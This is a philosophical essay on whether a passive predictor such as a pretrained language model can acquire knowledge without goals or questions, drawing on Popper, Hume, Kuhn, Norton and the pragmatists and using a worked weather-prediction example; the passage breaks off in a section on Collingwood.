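# Can a system without goals or questions acquire knowledge? The role of agency in observation and learning

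## What is meant by agency, observation, learning and knowledge

Karl Popper (1962) argued in the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* that observation is always selective. It "needs a chosen object, a definite task, an interest", as well as a point of view and a problem. He was opposing the belief that scientists first collect facts and only then arrive at theories, but his claim applies to all observation. If it is true, a system that merely receives data does not observe, because it has chosen no object and has no problem to solve. One may then doubt that it can come to know anything.

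Engineers now build systems that come close to this description. In the first phase of its training, a language model only predicts the next word or word fragment of text that people have already written. It is a passive predictor, a system that learns by predicting data it neither chose nor influenced. Yet this training seems to teach it a great deal. Millière and Buckner point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that a model trained only to predict text may come to translate between languages or solve mathematical problems. Perhaps these systems learn less than they appear to, perhaps Popper asked for too much, or perhaps his requirement holds but someone other than the system meets it. To choose among these answers, we need to know what "agency", "observation", "learning" and "knowledge" mean in the argument, and each word has more than one use.

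### Five senses of agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, very generally, as a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers usually narrow this to intentional action, which people typically perform for reasons. The word is still too broad for questions about learning, because it covers five things that can occur without one another. A tenant who finds a damp patch on her bedroom wall may do or have all five.

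She pulls out the wardrobe to look at the wall behind it. She is selecting data, because she chooses where to get information without changing the damp. Computer scientists have a formal version of the contrast. In *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026), a paper on inferring rules from example strings, a passive learner has no control over its data, while an active learner can query an oracle that returns correct answers. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes a common procedure in which the model scores a pool of unlabelled examples, a human labels the ones it is most uncertain about, and training resumes with the new labels. A ranking rule selects the examples, so the model doesn't need to have a goal.

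Next she opens the window on days picked by tossing a coin, and watches whether the patch shrinks. She is now intervening, which means setting a variable from outside instead of watching what value it takes. Setting the variable X to the value x is usually written do(X=x). The coin guards against confounding, in which a common cause produces a correlation between two things. If she opened the window only in fine weather, the weather might have dried the wall. Intervening can "dramatically simplify" learning causes, according to *Causality in the human niche* (2025).

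She also has a goal, a dry wall. On the standard philosophical account, desires, beliefs or intentions involving that goal explain what she does. There are less demanding accounts. The Stanford entry cites Barandiaran and colleagues, who attribute a minimal agency even to bacteria because a bacterium regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that keeps it in existence. It would then have a goal without representing one. Having a goal also doesn't always involve curiosity, since the tenant could want the wall dry without caring why it was wet.

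She does care, and asks whether the water is coming through the brick or condensing out of the air in the room. Asking a question here means treating some matter as unsettled and some facts as relevant to settling it, so printing a sentence that ends in a question mark is not enough. Inquiry is activity directed at settling the matter.

Finally, she tells her landlord that the gutter leaks, and he may fairly ask why she thinks so. In *Responsibility for Believing*, Hieronymi (2008) calls this answerability, meaning that others can rightly ask a person for her reasons, if any. When they ask about a belief, they are asking for considerations that bear on whether it is true, not for an account of how she came to hold it. Hieronymi also argues that nobody believes things at will but that we are still responsible for our beliefs. If so, a learner could be answerable for a belief even if it chose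 neither the belief nor the data it came from.

### Observation and the reception of data

The phrase "passive observation", common in the philosophy of science, contradicts Popper less than it seems to. Boyd and Matthiessen's *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology* gives the astronomer John Herschel's definitions of 1831. He defined observation as "noticing facts as they occur", with no attempt to influence how often they occur, and experiment as putting causes under our control into action. Herschel's observer does not intervene, but she may still select, and have an interest and a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a berry on a vine. Looking at its colour and shape is observation, while extracting the juice and testing it for copper is experiment. The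 person who only looks has still picked out a berry and attended to its colour. Boyd and Matthiessen go further and remark that every scientific form of data-gathering they know of involves deliberate agency in getting into the right position to learn.

Another question is whether observation requires a perceiver. Paul Feyerabend imagined measuring equipment that registers a quantity by itself, and argued that its outputs would test a theory just as well as records of human perception. Dudley Shapere called the detection of neutrinos from inside the sun "direct observation". If they are right, a device with no interests can serve as the observer. A follower of Popper will reply that people with interests built the device and chose where to point it. "Receiving data" is the safer phrase for what a passive predictor does, since it leaves this dispute open.

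### Storing, learning and knowing

A logbook of daily rainfall stores information that someone can read later, but it does not learn. Learning here means improving at a task as a result of data, and the test is performance on cases that the data did not contain. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* makes this point precise. A learner receives strings, each labelled as belonging or not belonging to some language, and must produce a device that sorts strings correctly. Sorting all the examples correctly is not sufficient evidence of success, because the device may match the target language on the sample and differ from it elsewhere.

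Knowledge is harder to define. On the traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows that p if p is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Not every philosopher accepts this analysis, and some doubt that knowledge can be analyzed at all. Philosophers much more widely agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* traces this idea through Bertrand Russell, who in 1912 contrasted knowing with believing what is true merely "by good luck". A working definition of knowledge is therefore being right other than by luck, though philosophers disagree about what rules luck out. Reliabilists say it is enough that the belief comes from a process that tends to yield truths, while virtue epistemologists say the success must come from the knower's own competence.

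Learning in this sense can happen without knowledge. For example, a pupil may notice that the answers in a true-or-false workbook alternate, and his marks then improve, even on pages he hasn't seen before. If the answers alternate only because of how the printer happened to order the questions, he has learned something useful, but he can correctly tick "true" beside a statement about the rivers of Peru without knowing anything about Peru.

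### Acquiring and possessing, and whose agency it is

Popper's sentence concerns how observations come about, so it belongs to a theory of acquiring knowledge rather than possessing it. The tenant who traced her damp patch to the gutter still knows about the gutter a year later, even while asleep, though she has stopped asking about it and lost interest. With trained networks, the possessor need not even have done the learning. If an engineer copies the numbers that make up a network onto a second machine, the second possesses whatever the first does, although it went through no training. An argument that acquiring knowledge requires questions therefore does not show that possessing it does. Answerability, by contrast, applies to a belief for as long as someone holds it, wherever it came from.

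The agency in the history of a piece of knowledge may also belong to someone other than the knower. A teacher picks the examples for a pupil. A designer decides what a machine records and what counts as an error. Natural selection, which chooses nothing in the literal sense, leaves animals with senses tuned to some differences and deaf to others. And the authors of a body of data may have asked the questions and run the experiments that it describes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a system to imitate records in which an expert first intervened on each of several variables and then used the results to reach a goal. While it learned, the system intervened on nothing. The interventions were in the records, and they were the expert's. (At test, the system did have to intervene for itself.)

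So the thesis that knowledge requires agency has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form requires an agent somewhere in the process that produced the knowledge. It is difficult to refute with any artificial system, since some agent has to assemble the data. The strong form requires the learner itself to be an agent. Passive predictors challenge the strong form much more than the weak one.

### How a passive predictor learns

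The learning consists in adjusting numbers so as to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the data. For a sequence of items x₁, x₂ and so on, the standard loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

that is, minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each item that in fact came next, given the earlier ones. With natural logarithms, an item predicted with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One given probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61. Confident mistakes cost the most.

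A very small predictor of wet and dry days might contain a single number, q, the probability that a day will be like the day before. Suppose its data cover eleven days, with three wet, then five dry, then three wet. It makes ten predictions, because no day precedes the first. The weather repeats eight times and changes twice, so the loss is −(8 log q + 2 log(1 − q)).

At the start, q is 0.5 and the loss is 6.93. The training procedure calculates the slope of the loss, 2/(1 − q) − 8/q, which is −12 here. A negative slope means that a larger q would lower the loss. The procedure then subtracts a small fraction of the slope, here 1/120, from q, which raises q to 0.6, and repeats the calculation from the new value.

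| Stage | q | Loss over ten predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 6.93 |
| After one step | 0.60 | 5.92 |
| After two steps | 0.67 | 5.42 |
| After three steps | 0.72 | 5.18 |
| Where the slope reaches zero | 0.80 | 5.00 |

Above 0.8 the loss rises again, reaching 5.45 at 0.9, because the two changes in the weather add so much more to it.

Suppose the weather over the next ten days repeats seven times and changes three times. With q at 0.8, the loss on these new days is 6.39, against 6.93 for the untrained predictor. The improvement carries over to new days, so the one-number predictor has learned. A lookup table that gave probability 1 to each of the eleven recorded days would only have stored them, because it would have zero loss on those days but no forecast for the twelfth.

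The predictor did not pick the days, cannot make it rain, and asked no questions. But its designer divided weather into wet and dry, ignored wind and temperature, and assumed that only the previous day matters. These choices supply at least part of what Popper called a point of view, the expectations or interests that make some things count as similar. A language model is trained with the same loss, but it predicts tokens (words or word fragments) instead of wet or dry days and typically has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one.

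In the weather example, "minimise the loss" seems to be the trainer's goal rather than the predictor's. The trainer wrote the loss, a procedure outside the predictor computes the slope, and the forecasts continue without the loss once training stops. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whose view Millière and Buckner report, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. A forecast that has no effect on later weather gives the predictor nothing of that kind to learn. Leonard Dung, however, includes accurate text prediction among the objectives that language models pursue. A function can also arise without anyone's intention through a history of selection, and training is such a history, because it kept the values of q that predicted well. Whether a function acquired in this way amounts to a goal depends on what one takes the word to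 require, and philosophers have not agreed on that. Millière and Buckner do warn against inferring that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else.

### Language models after pretraining

Pretraining is the only phase of a language model's training that fits the description of a passive predictor. In this phase, the model predicts the next token of existing text, often trillions of words of it. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training usually begins with a curated set of prompts and responses, which still come from outside the model but are chosen for a purpose. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and the training procedure adjusts it according to the reward. Here the model's own outputs help determine what it learns from. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues wrote that the vast majority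 of learning took place in the passive phase, and that it was unclear whether active training was needed to bring out causal abilities.

The contrast persists when a finished model is in use. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) describes some tests in which models adapted by playing games, and others in which they received examples they had no part in producing. A present-day chatbot's abilities are therefore poor evidence about prediction alone, unless someone has examined the model before its post-training.

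### What different kinds of evidence could decide

Philosophical argument can establish what a concept requires. If observing involves an interest by definition, no experiment will find a disinterested observer, and the question is then whether knowledge has to begin with observation in that sense. Theorems about learning and causation can establish what no learner could extract from certain data, but only under their stated assumptions. The history of science includes accidental discoveries and surveys that began without a hypothesis. These could refute a claim about how research must start, but they provide little evidence about a mind with no interests, because scientists have many interests.

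Experimenters can keep animals and people from acting while they look or listen, and then measure what they learned, but these subjects already have needs and an evolved nervous system. Experimenters can take away much more from a neural network. If even one network trained only on prediction acquired a world model, an internal structure that represents how the states of some domain change, then a world model could be learned without intervening or choosing data. Whether the network had a goal would still be arguable, and the choices of its designers and of the people who produced its data would still be part of the explanation. All of this has to be applied to the dispute over present AI systems, in which pretraining, reward and human questions are already mixed together.

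## Popper's argument that observation needs a problem

Popper was arguing against an ideal that philosophers usually trace to Francis Bacon, author of *Novum Organum* (1620). According to *Hanson on observation* (Feser, 2025), this ideal holds that science should begin by collecting observations free of theoretical preconceptions, because only such evidence could decide impartially between theories. Bacon himself wanted more than a collection of observations. He thought it childish to generalise from a count of favourable instances, and he proposed tables for comparing cases. An investigator of heat, for example, would list cases where heat is present, similar cases where it is absent, and cases where it varies. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill turned this kind of comparison into explicit rules. If ten people fall ill after a dinner and the only thing they have in common is that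 they ate the oysters, his method of agreement identifies the oysters as the cause.

William Whewell, a contemporary of Mill's, replied that such rules can be applied only after the hardest part of the work is done. Somebody must first describe the cases in terms that allow a comparison, for example by listing what each guest ate and not the colour of his waistcoat. Whewell held that discovery requires a mind to bring an idea to the facts, as Kepler brought the idea of an ellipse to the recorded positions of Mars. Mill answered that the ellipse was in the facts and that Kepler had only described it. Immanuel Kant had already made a similar point to Whewell's in 1787, in the preface to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He wrote that reason should approach nature like a judge who makes witnesses answer his questions, not like a pupil who listens to whatever the teacher chooses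 to say. Popper took from Kant the view that the human mind imposes laws on nature, but he denied that the laws have to fit, since people often find that nature doesn't follow them and have to give them up.

### The students and the notebooks

In the 1953 lecture that became the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper recalled an exercise he had given to physics students in Vienna about twenty-five years earlier. He told them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper concluded that the bare instruction "Observe!" is absurd.

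The students' question shows that they couldn't tell which observations would satisfy their lecturer, not that they could observe nothing. If he had refused to answer, most of them could have written something, perhaps that the room was cold or that the man in front had a torn collar. Popper might say that they would have noticed these things because they disliked the cold and knew what a collar should look like. That is plausible, but then a person can observe without a definite task, as long as she has some expectations and dislikes.

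Popper also told a story about a man who wrote down everything he could observe throughout his life and left the notebooks to the Royal Society as evidence for induction. Popper remarked that beetles are worth collecting but observations are not. However, the notebooks' value depends on what the man recorded. If he had noted the date on which the first swallow arrived each spring, someone studying migration a century later might use his notes to answer a question he never had. The story therefore supports the weak thesis, that somebody must have a question before the notes become evidence, better than the strong thesis, that the note-taker must have it.

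### Why repetition cannot come first

Popper developed his main argument, which does not depend on these anecdotes, against David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume had argued that no number of past instances can logically justify a conclusion about the next one, and Popper accepted this. But Hume also thought that people still expect the future to resemble the past because repeated experience of one thing following another produces a habit of expecting the second after the first. Popper believed that logic alone could refute this psychological explanation.

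No two events are exactly the same, since even two ticks of a clock occur at different times. A repetition can only be an event that is similar to another, and any two events are similar in some respects and different in others. So an event counts as a repetition only from a point of view that makes certain similarities matter. Popper noted that what is a repetition for a person may not be one for a spider. A learner must therefore have a point of view before it can learn anything from repetition. That point of view cannot be merely the result of earlier repetitions, because the learner would have needed a point of view to take those events as similar too, which leads to an infinite regress.

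Popper's example was an experiment on puppies that F. Bäge reported in 1933. Someone held a lighted cigarette near the puppies' noses. They sniffed at it once, turned away, and could not be persuaded to come back and sniff again. A few days later they bounded away, sneezing, at the mere sight of a cigarette or even a rolled piece of white paper. One bad experience was enough, which counts against a theory that learning relies on many repetitions. The puppies also treated the paper as another cigarette, although it did not smell like one.

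Suppose the puppies had also come across a smouldering log. The rolled paper resembles the cigarette in shape and colour, while the log resembles it in smell. Meeting the cigarette gives a puppy no reason to group it with one rather than the other. If the puppy goes by shape, it will run from harmless paper, and if it goes by smell, it will run from the log. Further experience might teach it that paper is harmless, but only if it sees the second roll of paper as the same kind of thing as the first. Experience can therefore correct a learner's existing point of view but cannot supply the first one.

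Hume has a defence, because he counted resemblance among the basic principles by which the mind connects ideas and did not claim that people acquire it through repetition. If people naturally respond to certain things as similar, repetition can build habits on those responses. Popper's argument therefore refutes the view that repetition alone produces habits, but leaves open that it is mostly responsible for them.

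### Where the first expectations come from

Popper compared asking whether the hypothesis or the observation comes first to asking whether the hen or the egg does. Just as an earlier kind of egg came before the hen, an earlier kind of hypothesis came before the observation. Scientists may devise a hypothesis to explain an observation, but the observation needed explaining only because it did not fit what they already believed. On this account, even an accidental discovery surprises people because they expected something else.

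If we trace theories and myths back to older and older ones, we eventually reach inborn expectations. A newborn baby "expects" to be fed, in the sense that it has responses suited to being fed. It need not be conscious of this expectation, which may be false, because someone may abandon the baby. Popper thought that one of the most important inborn expectations was to find regularities. This expectation can also be false, since an environment could be too chaotic for an animal to find any.

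In an essay reprinted in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper named the two theories of mind in this dispute. According to the bucket theory, the mind begins more or less empty, and material enters through the senses, accumulates, and somehow turns into knowledge. According to the searchlight theory, which he preferred, the mind directs its observations according to its expectations. Popper defined an observation as a perception that someone has planned and prepared, so we "make" observations but only "have" perceptions. By this definition, a system that only receives data cannot observe, because it does not plan what it receives. But the definition does not tell us whether such a system can learn from the perceptions or data it has.

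Popper gave a Darwinian explanation of where inborn expectations come from in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a lecture published in 1968. Sense organs such as the eye react only to certain events, so they incorporate expectations about what matters in an animal's surroundings. Variation produced these organs, and selection eliminated the worse ones because animals with badly mistaken expectations tended to die. The regress therefore ends with a process that had no point of view. If that is right, a learner can get its first point of view without the learner or anyone else choosing it.

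### From a point of view to an interest

So far, the argument shows that a learner needs a point of view. Popper wanted to conclude that observation also needs an interest and a problem. In the passage about repetition, he had described a point of view as a system of "expectations, anticipations, assumptions, or interests", so any one of these would be enough. Two pages later, he included an interest, a point of view and a problem among the things observation needs. He added that things can become similar or different only through their relation to needs and interests, but he gave no argument that this is the only way.

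Instead, he offered a remark by the psychologist David Katz that a hungry animal divides its environment into edible and inedible things, while an animal in flight sees escape routes and hiding places. This is good evidence that needs affect how animals classify things, but it does not show that classification requires needs. A coin-sorting machine has no interest in coins, yet it treats two coins as the same if they have the same diameter, whatever their dates. The bank that owns the machine does have an interest in coins, but the machine would sort them the same way if the bank closed down, because the width of its slots determines the result.

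An inborn expectation is not a goal, though perhaps it could fill the gap if it were. A farmer who expects rain is mistaken if none falls, while a farmer who only wants rain may be disappointed but has made no mistake. The two are easy to confuse in a newborn baby, which is both prepared for food and in need of it. Vision is a clearer case. People tend to interpret shading as if the light came from above, which is why a photograph of a crater can look like a hill when turned upside down. Their visual system relies on an assumption about where light comes from, but they don't have a goal of making it come from above.

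The expectation of regularity is a harder case. Popper connected it with a need to find regularities, and mentioned the pleasure a child takes in satisfying this need. A creature with such a need would have a goal that involves finding things out. However, the argument about similarity doesn't depend on the child's pleasure, and would apply equally to a learner that generalised from past cases without wanting to.

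It is also unclear what Popper counted as a problem. In the 1968 lecture he said that animals and even plants solve problems, and that a problem can exist before anyone notices it. His example was a nesting box he had been given for his garden. Birds ignored it for some years, then some blue tits inspected it, began to build, and soon gave up. Popper held that the box had presented an objective opportunity, and so a problem situation, whether or not any bird ever used it. If plants have problems, very few systems lack one, and a system that must predict the next item in a sequence may well have one. If a problem must instead resemble a scientist's question, Popper's requirement excludes the passive predictor but also the puppies.

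Popper said that an amoeba and Einstein both proceed by trial and error, but he saw an important difference between them. Einstein deliberately looks for his errors, while the amoeba dies with its mistaken expectations. Looking for one's own errors involves asking questions, and perhaps being answerable for one's beliefs. But a person does this with a guess she has already made, so it doesn't follow that she needed the same abilities to learn anything at all.

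### The stopped clock and the induction machine

Popper conceded to Hume that the repetition of sense impressions alone might produce one kind of expectation. A person in a room with a ticking clock may not hear it, yet notice when it stops, so she must in some sense have been expecting the next tick. But Popper insisted that repetition cannot explain most cases "of any interest".

This doesn't contradict his argument about similarity, provided that she already heard the ticks as alike. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that she needed an interest or a problem. She did not choose to listen, wanted nothing from the clock, and was thinking about something else, yet she formed an expectation about what would come next and noticed when it was wrong. Much the same is true of a passive predictor. Popper could still say that little of interest can be learned this way, but that would be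 an empirical claim, which no argument about the logic of similarity could establish.

Popper also considered a machine that learns by induction. In a simplified world consisting of a sequence of coloured counters, it would discover through repetition which counters follow which. He had "no doubt" that someone could build one. He argued that it would not refute him, even though it would learn from repetition without making bold guesses, because its makers must first decide what its world consists of, which things it will treat as similar, and what kinds of law it can discover. By making these decisions, they would have solved the problem of similarity for the machine.

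To illustrate what he meant, suppose that the counters arrive in the order large red, small blue, small red, large blue, and that this cycle repeats. A machine that registers only colour soon learns that red and blue alternate. A second machine registers only size, and its makers let it consider only the previous counter. It finds no pattern, because small and large counters follow each size equally often. If its makers let it consider the previous two counters, it can learn to predict every size correctly. The sequence is the same in each case, but what a machine can learn from it depends on decisions its makers took beforehand.

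Popper's reply refutes the view that repetition is sufficient by itself, and the mathematics of learning has since confirmed that a learner needs some built-in bias. But Popper allowed that the machine would learn if it had a framework, which he said its makers could provide. The interests behind that framework were the makers', and the machine did not have to share them to discover the laws. In this passage, then, he defended only the weak form of the thesis that knowledge requires agency.

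### Logarithm tables that nobody reads

The 1968 lecture seems at first to contradict the earlier one. Popper distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Subjective knowledge consists of dispositions to act, some inborn and some acquired. Objective knowledge consists of theories, problems and arguments themselves, whether or not anyone believes or even understands them. He imagined a computer that calculates and prints books of logarithms, perhaps to fifty decimal places. Libraries receive the books, but they are too cumbersome to use, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper claimed that each figure still contains objective knowledge, provided somebody could in principle decipher it, even a member of a civilisation that arose after the human race had died out.

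How can the same philosopher hold that observation needs an interest and that knowledge needs no knower? The claims are compatible if the first concerns how knowledge grows and the second concerns what can contain it. Popper summarised the growth of knowledge in a formula:

$$P_1 \rightarrow TT \rightarrow EE \rightarrow P_2$$

People begin with a problem (P₁) and propose a tentative theory (TT). They then eliminate errors (EE) through criticism or experiment, which leads them to a new problem (P₂). The theory can survive in a book after they have forgotten the problem, just as a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left.

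Popper illustrated this with a thought experiment in which all machines and tools disappear, along with everyone's memory of how to use them, but libraries and people's ability to learn from them survive. Civilisation might recover after much suffering. If the libraries disappeared too, it would not re-emerge for many millennia. In the first case, the books would preserve knowledge that nobody had, but people would have to read them, presumably while in urgent need of food and shelter, before they could use it.

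The logarithm tables complicate this reconciliation a little, because they may well include figures that no one had calculated before. If so, objective knowledge grew when the computer calculated them, even though it had no interest in logarithms. People had posed the general problem of calculating logarithms and given the computer a procedure for solving it, but nobody had asked about the fiftieth decimal place of each figure. The claim that growth begins with a problem is true of the tables only if the problem can belong to someone other than the producer of the new knowledge.

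By this standard, a network that learned only by prediction could contain objective knowledge. Popper tied such knowledge closely to language, so the text that a network prints would be a clearer example than the numbers inside it. But a book of logarithms also meets this standard, and nobody thinks the book knows any logarithms. People who ask whether a machine can know things usually want to know whether it is more like a mathematician or the book, and Popper's objective sense of "knowledge" does not distinguish between them. His subjective sense might be more useful, since training changes how a network is disposed to respond, though it is less clear whether the network has dispositions to *act*. Popper also thought that subjective knowledge was irrelevant to understanding science.

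### Theory-laden seeing

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson reached a similar conclusion about observation in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believes that the sun goes round the earth, sees the sun rise. Kepler, who believes that the earth turns, sees the horizon fall away from a stationary sun. Hanson called seeing "theory-laden" and wrote, in a sentence quoted in *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), that prior knowledge of a thing shapes one's observation of it. This supports Popper's claim that observation requires a point of view, but not his claim about interests, because Tycho and Kepler have much the same interest in the sun but different beliefs about it.

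Thomas Kuhn developed the idea in 1962, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three claims in his work. The first is that people with different concepts have different visual experiences. In one psychology experiment, people who were briefly shown a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one, and described the card correctly only after several exposures. The second is that scientists with different theories mean different things by the words in their reports. The third, which the encyclopedia describes as the most plausible, is that theories affect what scientists pay attention to. An Aristotelian physicist watching a pendulum would have measured the weight of the stone, the height to which it had been raised, and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo measured the radius, the angle and the time of each swing.

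Interests affect attention, and not always for the better. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd described a researcher studying orgasm in female stumptail macaques who used the male's heart rate as the signal to start recording. Lloyd pointed out that most of these orgasms occur when females have sex with one another. He replied that he knew this, but was interested only in the important ones. His interest in reproduction gave him something definite to observe, but also caused him to miss most of the orgasms he was supposed to be studying.

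Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that observations influenced by theory can still test theories fairly, because an observation may depend on some theory without depending on the one it tests. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier, for example, had opposing theories of combustion but reported the same changes in water level when they added a gas to a tube of air standing over water. Priestley took these changes to measure phlogiston, a substance he thought burning things gave off, while Lavoisier took them to measure oxygen.

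Scientists can also detect the influence of expectations and correct for it. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory watched a screen for faint flashes, which would show that certain elements were disintegrating. They reported flashes where Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and secretly switched the apparatus between its normal state and one in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions, and everyone involved agreed to reject the data.

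These replies limit the influence of theory on observation, but they don't imply that anyone can observe without expectations. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, philosophers increasingly agree that theory and observation are intertwined. The entry quotes Helen Longino, who holds that even data in their original state reflect the values and theories of the researchers who selected and organised them. If she is right, a system that learns from scientific data starts from what researchers have selected, even if it selects nothing itself.

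Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025), in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, restate Hanson's idea in terms of predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting its mistakes. On their account, a theory limits which models of the world a perceiver will consider. A system with no interests could also be limited in this way. The predictor of wet and dry days, for example, could consider only models in which tomorrow's weather depends on today's.

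### Norton's criticism

Popper went on to claim that induction is a myth. He said that scientists guess at theories and then try to refute them, rather than inferring them from repeated observations. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, traces this claim to a second regress, which doesn't involve similarity. Inferring laws from instances would need a principle of induction to justify it. Since this principle is not a truth of logic, it would have to be inferred from experience, and that inference would need a higher principle to justify it, and so on without end. Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach also accepted that induction lacked a justification, but tried to keep it anyway. Norton thinks Popper's response was the most responsible one available in the 1930s, but complains that it doesn't describe what scientists do.

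Darwin's *Origin of Species*, which uses the word "prediction" only seven times, argues from the success of pigeon breeders to the power of natural selection, and then that the theory best explains a huge range of facts. Both arguments are inductive in the broad sense that their conclusions go beyond what the evidence logically implies. Climate scientists likewise assign degrees of likelihood to their findings, using "virtually certain" for a probability of at least 99%. Popper could say only that a theory had survived its tests so far. Norton repeats Wesley Salmon's objection that a theory's past survival would then give us no reason to trust its next prediction. Popper had argued in 1953 that it is reasonable to rely on well-tested theories because we have no more rational option. But a government deciding whether to cut emissions wants to know whether the forecast is likely to be true,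 which it can't learn from Popper's answer.

Norton gives the example of a team that records everything at a newly discovered archaeological site before builders level it. The archaeologists then use the catalogue to support a theory about the inhabitants, for instance by treating charred bones as evidence of their diet. No further evidence will turn up, so the theory can't make new predictions about the site. Norton argues that the strength of the evidence does not depend on whether the theory or the evidence came first. If so, records made by people with no theory in mind can support one just as well as records made to test it. Popper could fairly reply that the archaeologists already knew how to recognise a charred bone, and so had a point of view. But they didn't need to have asked the question that their records later answered.

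Norton also offers his own account of what justifies induction, the material theory. He says there are no universal rules of induction, and that particular facts about a subject justify particular inferences within it. Darwin could argue from pigeons to other animals because animals in general have heritable traits, and because nature, like a breeder, can affect which of them survive. Norton thus agrees with Popper that instances alone support nothing. But he thinks facts supply the missing support, and a fact can justify an inference whether or not the person drawing it has any interest in the result.

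In a mature science, other inductive inferences support these background facts. A newborn animal or an untrained network starts with no such facts. Norton allows that a science in its early stages has to rely on provisional hypotheses that don't yet have much support. A new learner would have to do something similar, which is close to what Popper said about the newborn baby, whose first expectations come before any evidence and may be false.

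## Whether knowing requires inquiring: pragmatists, virtue theorists and reliabilists

A newborn baby's expectation of food may be true, but most philosophers would require something more before calling it knowledge, and they disagree about what. Some hold that knowledge has to come from inquiry, so a knower needs a question as well as a correct answer. Others hold that a true belief need only come from a dependable source, even if no one asked a question. A passive predictor probably knows nothing on the first view but may know a good deal on the second.

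### Peirce and Dewey on doubt

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician who founded pragmatism, described inquiry as a struggle to pass from doubt to belief. He thought of a belief as a habit that guides a person's actions when the occasion arises, and as a comfortable state that people try to keep. Doubt is uncomfortable, so it drives them to look for a belief that will end it. Once they have a firm belief they stop looking, even if it is false, so Peirce concluded that the sole object of inquiry is to settle opinion.

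Peirce insisted that inquiry must begin with a "real and living" doubt. Someone who writes down "Do other people exist?" without doubting it has not started to inquire. He also held that an inquiry can start from propositions that nobody actually doubts, even if it is possible to doubt them.

Peirce argued that even if people only want to settle their opinions, some ways of doing so work better than others. He recalled a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Avoiding newspapers works until a man meets people who disagree with him and begins to suspect that their opinions are as good as his. *Reflections on Inquiry and Truth Arising from Peirce's Method* (Wiggins 2006) quotes Peirce's later summary of the essay, which says that the conception of truth develops gradually as experience acts on these attempts to settle opinion. Peirce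 recommended the method of science, which lets something that our thinking cannot affect determine what we believe.

Peirce's thesis is about how people revise their beliefs. He assumed that they already have many beliefs they have never doubted, and he did not say that these fall short of knowledge. He also allowed that some habits of reasoning are inborn. A person who sees a spinning copper disc stop between the poles of a magnet will infer that other copper discs would do the same, because she has a habit of expecting one piece of copper to behave like another. Peirce judged such a habit by whether it generally produces true conclusions from true premises, much as a reliabilist would.

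Something outside a system can correct its settled mistakes, even if the system has no doubts and so may have no reason to correct them itself. The training procedure corrected the weather predictor, which did not need to feel uneasy first.

John Dewey, a younger pragmatist, made a stronger claim in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929). He attacked what he called the spectator theory of knowledge, which holds that knowing, like looking at a view, leaves its object unchanged. According to a summary in the Gifford Archives, he blamed the old separation of knowledge from action for limiting human progress. For Dewey, inquiry begins in an unsettled situation. The inquirer defines the problem, tries something, and sees what follows. Dewey described knowledge as "the completed resolution of the inherently indeterminate or doubtful" (quoted in Hauptli's 2014 *Lecture Supplement* on the book). He warned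 against assuming that we have knowledge as soon as a feeling of uncertainty gives way to one of assurance, a mistake that Peirce's talk of settling opinion tends to encourage.

Dewey held that perceiving something is not enough to know it. A woman who wakes up hot only feels the heat. She knows something about it once she has thrown off the blanket, then turned down the radiator, and found which made the difference. Dewey's knower therefore has to both ask a question and intervene. In his *Logic* (1938), he defined knowledge as whatever brings an inquiry to a satisfactory end. This is a thesis about justification, because the inquiry entitles a person to assert its result.

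Dewey's account suits experimental science, which he had in mind, better than it suits astronomy. Hauptli reports Dewey's view that observing a natural system always involves acting on it and changing it. But an astronomer acts only on her telescope, not on a galaxy whose light left it before there were any people. Also, if "knowledge" just means the result of an inquiry, then the claim that all knowledge comes from inquiry is true by definition, and anyone who thinks the woman already knew she was hot will want a reason to adopt that definition.

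### Collingwood's questions

R. G. Collingwood taught philosophy at Oxford and spent his summers excavating Roman sites. In his *Autobiography* (1939) he wrote that digging had taught him that one finds things out only by answering a definite question. He might begin by asking whether a site had been occupied in the Flavian period (AD 69 to 96). This was too vague to guide the digging, so he would ask whether the Flavian coins and potsherds were strays or had been left by people living there at the time. He would then work through the possible ways of finding out, until he could say that the Romans had built an earth and timber fort there in one particular year and abandoned it in another.

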